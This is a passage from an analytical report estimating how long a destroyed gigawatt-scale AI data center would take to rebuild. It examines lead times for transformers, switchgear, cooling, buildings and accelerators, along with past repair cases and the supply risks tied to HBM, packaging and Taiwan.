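The study can't be used to estimate how long a rebuilder's order will take, because its model leaves out factory capacity, lead times, stocks and prices. Yao and Dvorkin note that limits on factory output could make real shortages worse than those in their results. The study's order of priority may also be the reverse of what a rebuilder would face. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, quotes Dvorkin as expecting transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium,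 and big data center companies can usually pay more than small utilities.

A single site could also be rebuilt during a national transformer shortage. The reference site needs roughly 1 gigavolt-ampere (1,000 megavolt-amperes) of large transformers. Even in the fast-growth scenario, this is less than 0.2% of the roughly 630 gigavolt-amperes of grid transformers, of all sizes, that the model projects the United States will obtain in 2030. The shortage would affect the site's owner mainly by lengthening the queue and reducing the number of suitable factory slots that other buyers are willing to give up.

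### Repairs and replacements in past emergencies

Some damaged transformers can be repaired instead of replaced. On April 16, 2013, an attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, damaged 17 transformers. Crews were able to repair them, so the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, returned the substation to service in 27 days. Ordering 17 new transformers would have taken far longer, even though they were easier to buy in 2013 than they are now.

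The Metcalf repair time is a useful lower figure for the reference site only if the damage is similar. If a fire or an internal fault has ruined the windings, a specialist shop has to rebuild them, which can take many months and requires moving the transformer there and back. An estimate should wait for the electrical tests, or give one figure for repairable damage and another for replacement.

Owners have replaced large transformers within weeks when a suitable one already existed. In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm damaged a generator step-up transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The owner obtained an unused one from a canceled nuclear project in Washington State, and the reactor was back in service after about six weeks. In May 2015, a transformer failed and caught fire at the Indian Point nuclear plant in New York. The plant's owner had a spare and restarted the reactor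 in less than three weeks.

At Salem and Indian Point, transport and installation took weeks, and nobody had to wait for a factory to build a replacement. But each case involved one failed transformer at a largely intact site. The reference site would need several matching units, and crews might have to rebuild foundations and connections first. Still, the cases show that an outage can be shorter than the two-year lead time for a new transformer if the owner can find a compatible one. Shared spares and mobile substations might provide one, at least for part of the load.

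The owner could also buy a unit that a manufacturer is already building for another customer. US transmission lines use a fairly small set of standard voltages, so a match is more likely than the figure of 1.3 units per design might suggest. Engineers would still have to check that the transformer suited the local grid and the site's medium-voltage equipment.

### Whether commercial lead times apply after an attack

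It would usually be worth it for a wealthy owner to pay extra for faster delivery. In November 2025 the South Korean manufacturer LS Electric announced a $312 million contract to supply 525-kilovolt transformers for a large data center in the southeastern United States. If the reference site needed a similar order, paying double would add about $300 million. A year's delay would cost a gigawatt campus more than $5 billion, according to the rough estimate based on Carnegie's model, so the owner would recover the extra $300 million if it saved about three weeks.

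That contract also illustrates delivery times for an ordinary order. Reuters reports that deliveries will run from 2027 to 2029, so the first transformers should arrive at least 13 months after the announcement and the last ones possibly four years after it. The schedule may follow the data center's planned growth, in which case LS Electric could have delivered the later units sooner.

A buyer can pay for an earlier production slot only if a manufacturer or another customer agrees to give one up. Governments can sometimes force them to. Siemens Government Technologies wrote that priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, a US law for putting urgent national orders ahead of commercial ones, would likely reduce lead times. The US government would first have to decide that an AI cluster deserved such a rating. The law also does not bind foreign factories, which make most of the large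 transformers used in the US, so the government would need help from allies or have to rely on the few domestic plants.

If the owner gets to the front of the queue and reuses the old design, making and delivering the first transformer takes 3 to 8 months, on the 2015 figures, and installing it takes perhaps another month. Suppose the site needs four 300-megavolt-ampere units and the factory finishes one every six weeks (both figures are invented). The fourth would then arrive about four months after the first. The site could restart at 30% power after 4 to 9 months, if the rest of the equipment were ready, and have all four transformers installed after 8 to 13 months.

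This is far less than the commercial average of 29 months, but restoring full power would still take longer than the six months that Delaney's argument about deterrence requires. With a repair like the one at Metcalf, or a set of compatible spares, it could take well under six months. An estimate for the reference site therefore depends more on whether the transformers can be repaired and what the owner can obtain elsewhere than on whether the latest survey average is 120 or 140 weeks.

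Priority also helps less when many owners need it. After an attack on a single campus, manufacturers could move a few orders forward with little delay to other customers. If a war had damaged substations across the country, as in Ukraine, the AI company would be competing with utilities that supply hospitals and water systems. A government that controlled the queue might well put those utilities first, and the AI company could then wait longer than the average commercial customer.

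## Replacing switchgear, cooling plant and buildings

While waiting for new transformers, the owner of the reference site can work on the remaining electrical equipment, the cooling plant and the buildings in parallel. Most of the equipment takes 6 to 10 months to arrive, much less than a new large transformer, but backup generators can take two years and the buildings probably take more than a year. If the owner repairs the transformers or finds spares, the generators or the buildings could determine the reopening date instead.

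### Switchgear and backup power

The table starts from 2026 lead times for the Americas in *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives the longest waits in North America. The Compute Law Blog is weaker evidence because it is anonymous, but it has separate figures for generators and chillers.

| Equipment | Linesight, 2026 | Other figures |
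|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Low 30s to 40 weeks (7–9 months) | Wood Mackenzie: 44 weeks, average for switchgear, April–June 2025; McKinsey: up to 80 weeks |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | Low 30s to 40 weeks (7–9 months) | Compute Law Blog: 40 to 72 weeks |
| Large backup generators | 100 to 105 weeks (23–24 months) | Compute Law Blog: 52 to 80 weeks |
| Chillers and cooling towers | About 26 to 40 weeks (6–9 months) | Compute Law Blog: 40 to 60 weeks for large chillers |
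| Factory-built cooling modules | About 38 weeks (9 months) | None |

Lead times for standard switchgear seem to have shortened slightly. Wood Mackenzie's average fell by about three weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and Linesight reports modest improvement by 2026. The 80 weeks in the table is an upper limit, but a rebuilder could wait nearly that long because, according to McKinsey, the big cloud companies reserve production slots early and pay premiums for reliable delivery dates.

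It is unclear whether the improvement will last. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the supplier Hubbell's sales to data centers rose by more than 80% in a year. But Linesight found that more than 80% of suppliers of long-lead equipment are investing in new or larger factories.

These figures mostly describe the switchgear that distributes power within the site. The substation also needs breakers that can interrupt a fault at transmission voltage, often 230 kilovolts or more. These breakers probably take longer to get, but Wood Mackenzie's average does not separate them from site switchgear, and the "high-voltage" switchgear in its tariff estimates stops at 75 kilovolts. A 2026 Wood Mackenzie analysis, cited by the American Public Power Association, gives 18 to 36 months for critical electrical components, a range that probably includes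 large transformers. However, breakers come in standard ratings for voltage, current and fault level, so a nearby utility is more likely to have a usable spare breaker than a usable spare transformer.

The small transformers beside each building could also cause delays. According to Wood Mackenzie, the average wait for a common three-phase type rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter of 2025.

Backup generators have the longest lead time in the table, and Linesight says it has grown from 60 to 70 weeks in 2024. An owner who insisted on full backup before reopening might still be waiting for diesel generators after the transformers, chillers and accelerators were working. A training cluster can usually reopen without backup generators because it can resume from checkpoints after an outage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly install backup capacity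 well below their peak power.

Some equipment still needs backup power, including coolant pumps, storage, network controls and fire systems. Suppose this equipment draws 5% of the reference site's power, or 50 megawatts (an invented share). Twenty 2.5-megawatt generators would cover it, compared with 400 for the whole site. An owner could plausibly rent or buy 20 used units within weeks, then add the rest after reopening. A cluster that serves customers needs more backup, so the owner might reopen the site for training first.

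### Cooling plant

A large campus uses many units of a few types of cooling machine. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 air-cooled chillers at xAI's second Memphis campus in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts. At that ratio, the reference site's 770 megawatts of servers would need about 470 chillers.

With an order that large, the quoted lead time may cover only the first chillers. If the first came after 30 weeks and the factory then shipped 10 a week (both figures are invented), the last would arrive 47 weeks later. The owner can split the order between manufacturers and restart each building as its own chillers arrive. Rented machines can provide some of the missing cooling. Epoch AI suggests that mobile coolers might supplement the permanent ones as Colossus 2 expands.

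Dense racks also need *coolant distribution units*, whose pumps, filters and heat exchangers connect the chip coolant to the building's water loop. Linesight gives no separate lead time for them. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of experts surveyed by the consultancy Turner & Townsend said the supply chain was not well equipped to deliver advanced cooling for AI sites. These opinions can't be converted into a lead time, but they are a reason to order the units on the first day.

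After installing the pipework, crews have to flush and filter the cooling loops before connecting any accelerators, because the channels in a cold plate are often narrower than a millimeter and a little welding debris can block them. In a damaged building, crews may also have to replace pipes that look sound but contain soot or corrosion.

Factories can assemble pumps, pipes, valves and controls into a module and test it before shipping. This shortens the work on site but does little to shorten the wait for the factory to deliver. Linesight reports that lead times for cooling modules rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 weeks, partly because the modules need more skilled factory labor. For electrical modules, one late breaker can also delay the whole unit.

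Whether a module helps therefore depends on what the site is waiting for. Suppose loose parts arrive after 30 weeks and take 14 weeks to assemble, while a module arrives after 38 weeks and takes 4 weeks to connect (the 14 and 4 weeks are invented). If the building is ready, the module saves two weeks. If the building takes more than a year, the loose parts would arrive long before anyone could install them, but modules would still reduce the number of workers needed inside.

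Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in northern China, is a rough guide to how long it takes to replace the cooling on standing buildings. Globaïa (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, dates the first new chillers on three buildings there to July 2024. The chillers looked fully installed in a satellite image from September 2025, 14 months later. They may have been ready earlier, and Alibaba was not responding to an emergency, so a rebuilder with the equipment on hand could probably work faster.

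### Clearing, construction and commissioning

Replacing a building involves five stages:

1. **Clearing.** Crews demolish unsafe structures and remove debris, including spilled diesel and coolant. Investigators and insurers may want to examine the wreckage first.
2. **Foundations.** Contractors pour concrete for the building and the heavy equipment around it. Concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, though builders can often start loading it sooner.
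3. **Shell.** Crews put up the frame, walls and roof. Once the building keeps out rain, work inside can proceed in any weather.
4. **Fit-out.** Electricians, pipefitters and network technicians install the power equipment, cooling loops, racks and cables.
5. **Commissioning.** Engineers test each machine, then each system, then everything together. They use *load banks*, large heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would, so they can test a hall before its accelerators arrive.

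OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how long these stages can take. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, land clearing began in June 2024 and the first shell was finished in December. Work on the first two buildings above ground began in September 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and thousands of people worked on them around the clock. The first 200 megawatts were operational in September 2025, so clearing and foundations took about three months, the first shell another three, and the remaining work nine.

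Those nine months may include waiting for equipment, but they suggest that finishing the inside takes longer than putting up the outside. If a fire gutted a hall but left its frame sound, the owner would save at most six of the 15 months.

The shell at Abilene went up far faster than usual. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a shell in most US markets. Connect CRE reports that the property firm JLL puts the whole build time for a 50-megawatt center at 18 months. The sources may count from different starting points or include different work in the "shell". Abilene also had a repeated building design and an unusually large workforce. The reference site's owner would have the same reasons to pay for night shifts, because each month of delay would cost more than $400 million at the rough rate based on Carnegie's model.

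Even a well-funded owner may not find enough workers. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) points out that construction suppliers are largely regional and that data centers are already straining them in places like Virginia and Texas. The reference site would need about seven buildings of Abilene's size, and starting them all at once might take workers from the owner's next campus.

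### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI records when land clearing or construction starts at each large campus, when the first building begins operating, and when the whole facility reaches 1 gigawatt. Low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days in clear weather, show when land is cleared and roofs are completed. Sharper images are less frequent but show cooling equipment. Permits and company statements help fill the gaps.

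To estimate how much power the computers can use, the researchers count the cooling units and infer the capacity of each from its type, size and fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size could shift by months the estimated date when a campus reaches 1 gigawatt.

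Satellite images can't show technicians installing racks, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. For example, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts seven buildings in Indiana as operational on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for over five months.

The build time for those seven buildings depends heavily on which dates are used. Epoch AI's dates give 16 months from the start of land clearing in February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction started in September 2024 and that the buildings were running within seven months. An owner whose land is already level might reasonably count from September, but that excludes site preparation and any equipment orders Amazon placed beforehand.

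The 150 days can also be too short. Oracle, which owns the accelerators at Abilene, implied in an April 2026 post that only 200 megawatts were running there. Epoch AI then moved its date for 600 megawatts from April 1 to late May, and for the last two buildings from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). For a rebuild, 150 days is better treated as the time from roof to operation when the equipment and workers are ready.

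In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five US campuses to reach 1 gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, including figures from its *AI data centers updates* (2026). In the table, 770 megawatts of IT power counts as 1 gigawatt of total power, the same ratio as at the reference site.

| Campus | Land clearing began | Forecast for 1 GW | When it reached the reference site's size | Months from clearing |
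|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 13 to 16 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | February 2024 | January 2026 | By October 2026 | 32 at most |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | June 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | About 29 |
| Meta Prometheus | Not compared | May 2026 | Not by late November 2026 | Not yet known |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Not compared | March 2026 (borderline) | Not by late November 2026 | Not yet known |

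At least four of the five campuses missed their forecasts, though not always because of construction. Epoch AI has since removed some Meta buildings from its count because they do not hold the AI hardware it had assumed. The table still suggests that a campus of this size takes one to two and a half years to build, and that forecasts made a few months ahead can be several months too optimistic.

The first stage of a gigawatt site opens much sooner than the full site. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power less than eight months after site clearing began. Abilene's first phase took about 15 months. An operator who reopened in stages would therefore resume some work well before the whole site was rebuilt.

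### xAI's first Memphis cluster

xAI's first Colossus cluster is the usual evidence that a company can build much faster. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, say the company built it "from scratch in 122 days." That describes the cluster but not the building, which was a disused Electrolux appliance factory, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. xAI therefore skipped the land clearing, most of the foundations and the shell.

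The company also ran gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a full grid supply. According to gentic.news, the turbines' permits expire in 2027, and xAI expects to rely on two utility substations and 150 megawatts of batteries by then.

The 122 days produced only the first stage of the 300-megawatt facility that articles often describe. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024 and the second 100,000 to February 2025, more than five months later. At about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including servers, the first stage needed roughly 150 megawatts of IT power, about a fifth of the reference site's.

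The Memphis cluster was built in 122 days, or just over 17 weeks, which is shorter than every lead time in the equipment table. Lead times were different in 2024, but a company buying today could match that speed only if most of the equipment came from stock, rental fleets, earlier orders or other buyers' production slots. The build is good evidence of how fast crews can install equipment they already have, but little evidence of how fast an owner with nothing on order could rebuild.

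Colossus 2 is a better comparison for the reference site because it is larger and its timeline is more complete. It also began beside an existing building and used turbines. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported an estimate that the site could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts. Based on Epoch AI's dates, the interval was roughly six to eight months, which is still very fast.

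### What a destroyed site keeps

A strike or fire that destroys the equipment leaves the owner with the land and usually the roads, drainage and buried pipes. Fiber-optic cables in underground ducts often survive, and where they don't, contractors can usually pull new ones through the same ducts. The owner may be able to reuse the foundations after engineers test the concrete. On Abilene's timeline, doing so would save less than three months, and it would commit the owner to roughly the old layout, which may not suit newer racks and cooling.

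Existing permits can save more time, particularly where local opinion has turned against data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future ones, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. An older site may not be allowed to rebuild under such a ban. Many US zoning codes let an existing use continue after the rules change, but end that protection if the building is mostly destroyed or stays empty for too long, often a year. The owner should check the deadline and apply to rebuild early, even if the equipment is two years away. Replacing generators with the same models may also avoid a new air-quality review.

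The grid connection is probably the most valuable thing left at a destroyed site. Getting power to a new US site takes four years on average, according to JLL figures that Lovely cites, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average. If the lines to the destroyed site are intact and its contract still holds, the owner can skip most of that wait and replace only the damaged equipment.

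Some utility contracts require customers to pay for reserved capacity even when they use none of it, and some let the utility reassign capacity after a long period without use. A larger rebuild could trigger new grid connection studies. An owner who wants to rebuild on the same site should get written confirmation of the connection within the first weeks, before other customers ask for the power.

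An owner who faces an ordinary wait for transformers can rebuild in about two and a half years, whereas a new site with an average wait for power takes four. Moving might still be faster than rebuilding if the owner can find a site that already has a grid connection, such as an old factory or a half-finished campus with spare capacity. Epoch AI notes that the AI center planned at Lordstown will probably use the grid because the old factory there already has a connected substation. A finished building without power would not help. According to Globaïa's data, a completed Microsoft building in San Antonio probably could not operate until July 2024 because its substation was unfinished.

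## Replacing the accelerators

Accelerators account for most of the reference site's $23 billion of IT hardware. Although large AI companies want more of them than they can buy, an owner with good access to suppliers could probably replace one site's accelerators within a few months, because factories already make enough for roughly six such sites every quarter. Production would limit replacement if many sites were destroyed at once or if Taiwan's factories stopped shipping.

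### From a blank wafer to a working rack

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but have no chip factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for them. TSMC starts with a *wafer*, a silicon disc 30 centimeters across, and builds up the circuits on it in dozens of patterned layers. Extra staff can do little to shorten this sequence. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into separate processors, called dies.

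Meanwhile, memory makers produce *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which comes in stacks of 8 or 12 memory chips joined by vertical wires. Each accelerator needs several stacks beside its processor because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough. *Advanced packaging* joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the most widely used. Packaging can't begin until both parts are ready, and a failed attempt can ruin both.

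Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards, fit the boards into trays, and install the trays in racks with power supplies, coolant pipes and switches. Finished racks usually travel by air. At the site, technicians connect them with fiber-optic cables and *transceivers*, which convert electrical signals to light and back. The last step is *burn-in*, running the machines at full load for days so that weak parts fail before real work starts.

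The table's figures for testing and packaging come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The others are rough estimates based on typical industry practice. The last column assumes that any memory and networking equipment the buyer still needs is ready.

| Stage | Duration | Time left for a buyer who takes over at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | 14–20 weeks | 34–52 weeks, including the wait for HBM |
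| HBM fabrication and stacking (in parallel) | 20–26 weeks | 34–52 weeks |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 1–4 weeks | 15–30 weeks |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 6–10 weeks | 14–26 weeks |
| Boards, trays and racks | 3–6 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Switches, cables and transceivers (in parallel) | 12–26 weeks | Must arrive with the racks |
| Shipping | 1–2 weeks | 5–10 weeks |
| Installation and burn-in | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |

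HBM takes longer to make than the processor, so packaging can't start until the HBM is ready. If everything has to be made from scratch, the first racks would enter service about 8 to 12 months after the order, and filling the site would take longer.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. This broadly supports the table's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for these later stages.

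### Taking over accelerators already in production

A buyer with priority can take over accelerators meant for other customers, thousands of which are at every stage in the table, instead of starting from a blank wafer. Taking over finished accelerators would cut the wait for the first racks to 8 to 16 weeks, and taking over finished racks would cut it to 5 to 10 weeks. The buyer would also need matching switches and transceivers, which could take longer than the racks if they had to be made from scratch.

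In January 2026, Nvidia's accounts listed $8.8 billion of unfinished products, valued at production cost. If three-quarters of that value was in accelerators, and Nvidia sells them for about four times their cost, those accelerators would have sold for about $26 billion, slightly more than the reference site's hardware cost. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of the unfinished accelerators had reached packaging. Nvidia's sales have grown a lot since January 2026.

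Nearly all of these products are already on order, so replacing a destroyed cluster quickly means delaying another order. The easiest orders to delay may be the owner's own orders for other sites. Nvidia announced in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that AWS would deploy another 2 million Nvidia accelerators over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. If AWS lost a site, it could send those deliveries there and open a new campus later. An AI company that rents its cluster would need the cluster's owner to do this.

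Some buyers might also willingly give up their place in the queue. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that accelerators usually arrive at the end of construction, and warns that as delivery schedules become fixed in advance, chips could sit in warehouses if a site's power is late. A buyer whose power is late loses little by accepting a later delivery, and may prefer that to paying for idle chips. Governments may also have legal powers to move an order forward.

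Paying for priority on accelerators makes most sense if the halls survived or the owner has another hall with power and cooling, because each week saved on delivery could then bring the restart forward by a week. If the owner has to rebuild the halls, even accelerators ordered from scratch could arrive before the halls are ready. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said that land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out." It would still be sensible to reserve the accelerators early and schedule delivery for when the halls open, since chips lose value in storage.

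### Order commitments and supply in late 2026

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments are Nvidia's promises to buy from its suppliers, not orders from its customers, and they show how far ahead it has reserved production.

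Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, with costs of 28% to 29% of that, roughly $37 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than ten quarters of production, though it will run out sooner if sales keep growing. A newcomer who went directly to the factories would find much of their future capacity taken, but Nvidia's customers can benefit from the capacity it has already reserved.

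*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple dominating the allocation. Packaging capacity is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI puts it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

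HBM looks scarcer. SK hynix, a South Korean company and one of only three large HBM makers, told investors in October that its output was effectively sold out through 2029. Customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. But Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that signed contracts cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the sold-out claim depends on orders still under discussion. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and still gets requests for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*.

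Memory makers have an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but their customers' behavior supports the claim. SK hynix said that some customers plan to use stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12 so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. Buyers would be unlikely to accept less memory per stack if they could get all they wanted.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 also suggest that HBM limits accelerator production. The four main US designers of accelerators used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter, but only 84% by the fourth, as TSMC expanded. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to more than 90% in late 2025. They used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor capacity, so in an emergency TSMC could make more AI processors by making fewer for phones. Little HBM could be diverted in the same way, because almost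 all of it already goes into accelerators.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which widens the choice of replacements, but these chips come from the same factories. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined performance equaled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The accelerators for one reference site would be about a twentieth of that plan.

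Amazon's output is smaller. Epoch AI projected about 390,000 Trainium chips for the first quarter of 2026, and Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit has since gained more capacity at TSMC.

### One site's share of world output

The reference site has about 770 megawatts for servers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Abilene campus was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, which is about 2 kilowatts each. At that rate:

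770 megawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 385,000 accelerators

They would fill about 5,300 racks. The earlier upper figure of 550,000 accelerators assumed only 100 kilowatts a rack.

The site's $23 billion of IT hardware equals 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue for one quarter. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If its share of new sales is similar, replacing the hardware would take about 13% of the world's AI hardware output for a quarter, measured by spending.

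Computing performance gives another estimate of the site's share of quarterly sales. By specification, a GB200 accelerator performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site holds just under 1 million H100-equivalents. The world had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of all sales to date. That implies sales of roughly 3 million in the last quarter of 2025. Sales double every nine months, so they would reach about 6 million in the third quarter of 2026. The site's accelerators would equal 16% of that quarter's sales.

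Both methods are crude. The first treats all IT hardware spending as if it went to accelerator makers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. But the results agree fairly well, and 15%, or two weeks of world output, is a reasonable round figure.

Factories make enough accelerators to replace those at one site, so the owner's wait depends mainly on how much of that output other buyers give up. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If it also receives a quarter of new output, its own deliveries could refill the reference site in about eight weeks, but those accelerators would be diverted from another Google site.

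That conclusion is weaker for a site built around one company's less common chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, the reference site would need about 940,000 Trainium2 chips. Replacing them would take seven months of Amazon's entire output at the rate projected for early 2026. Output has probably risen since then, and the newer Trainium3 does more work per chip, so the wait might be shorter. Amazon could also buy Nvidia's accelerators, but it would have to change the racks and adapt its software.

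### Losing several sites

The same calculation shows when production starts to matter. The table assumes 15% of a quarter's output per site and no growth in output.

| Sites lost | Accelerators | Share of a quarter's world output | Time to replace with all output | Time to replace with a quarter of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385,000 | 15% | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 45% | 6 weeks | 23 weeks |
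| 5 | 1.9 million | 75% | 10 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 10 | 3.9 million | 150% | 20 weeks | 78 weeks |

These times cover only making the accelerators. Assembly, shipping and installation add another 8 to 16 weeks, as shown in the first table. If output keeps doubling every nine months, a quarter of output would replace five sites in about 30 weeks instead of 39, and ten sites in about 49 weeks instead of 78.

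Accelerator production would limit replacement once somewhere around five to ten sites were destroyed. Replacing ten would take the world's entire output of new accelerators for more than four months, and no buyer or government could plausibly claim all of it. The owners of the destroyed sites would also be competing with one another, and companies with intact sites would have less reason to give up deliveries because computing would be scarcer.

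Factories could not expand quickly enough to help much. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment alone has lead times of at least seven to nine months. New memory factories take longer, which is one reason SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Any extra output in the first year would have to come mostly from expansion already under way.

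However, losing ten sites would probably mean losing many large transformers and buildings too. If those took two years to replace, a quarter of the world's accelerator output over that time would be enough to replace the accelerators.

### Newer accelerators in an older hall

An owner who loses a cluster today will probably replace it with a different generation of accelerator. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell generation that includes the GB200, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. A site that takes 18 months to rebuild might open with an even newer generation.

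An owner who replaces destroyed chips with newer ones needs fewer of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for server power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. This implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year. At that rate, after 18 months, about 450 megawatts of servers could do the work that needed 770 before.

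The saving could also let the site regain its old capacity sooner. With cooling and other overheads, 450 megawatts of servers would need about 585 megawatts from the grid. Two 300-megavolt-ampere transformers could just supply that, so the owner might not need to wait for the other two. But rivals would also have newer accelerators, so a site that only regained its old capacity would have fallen behind the largest sites.

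The hall may not suit the new racks. Newer accelerators generally do more work per watt, but each one draws more power, so each rack gives off more heat. If the old hall supplied 144 kilowatts to each rack and the new racks needed 216 (an invented figure), the owner could fill only two-thirds of the positions without exceeding the hall's total power. Even then, the owner might have to replace cables and coolant pipes sized for the old racks, and would have to replace the electrical equipment if the new racks used 800 volts.

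This matters most when the building has survived, because an owner who has to build new halls can design them for the new racks from the start. Redesigning intact halls might take months, so their owner could reasonably prefer the old generation if anyone still has it. SiliconANGLE advises buyers to write such fallbacks into their contracts, for instance Blackwell in place of Vera Rubin.

Older accelerators become hard to buy once factories switch to the next generation, but unsold stock sometimes exists. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s, probably intended for Chinese customers. Together they would have provided about 70% of the reference site's computing capacity. But at about 1.5 kilowatts each they would have needed more than 1,000 megawatts of server power, so the site could have run only about half a million of them.

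Mixing generations also causes difficulties, because in a run that divides its work evenly, faster accelerators sit idle until the slower ones finish. An owner who has salvaged some of the old racks may do better to serve customers with them and train only on the new ones.

### Dependence on Taiwan

All these estimates assume that Taiwan's factories keep shipping. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced processors, and nearly all high-end accelerators use its CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI. Some of its processor capacity is in Arizona, but AsiaAI.FYI notes that wafers made there may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Many of the servers that hold the accelerators also come from Taiwan.

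If a blockade, war or earthquake cut world output by 90%, the reference site would need 150% of a quarter's remaining production instead of 15%. Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because the remaining factories could not immediately make the same accelerators. Moving a processor design to another manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel, usually takes a year or more of engineering before production can begin.

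Samsung has started installing equipment at its first chip factory in Taylor, Texas, 권 reports, and the factory may eventually provide an alternative. South Korean factories could keep making HBM, but the memory is of little use for accelerators without processors and packaging. Accelerators that had already left Taiwan would keep reaching data centers for perhaps two to four months, and buyers would probably compete fiercely for them.

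A war between the United States and China could both destroy a cluster and cut off Taiwan's chip output, so a planner should not treat the two losses as independent risks. Taiwan is one of the most likely places for such a war to start. An estimate for that case should assume that few new accelerators will arrive for a year or more, and that the owner will have to rely mainly on those already installed elsewhere.

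## Replacing accelerators in China under US export controls

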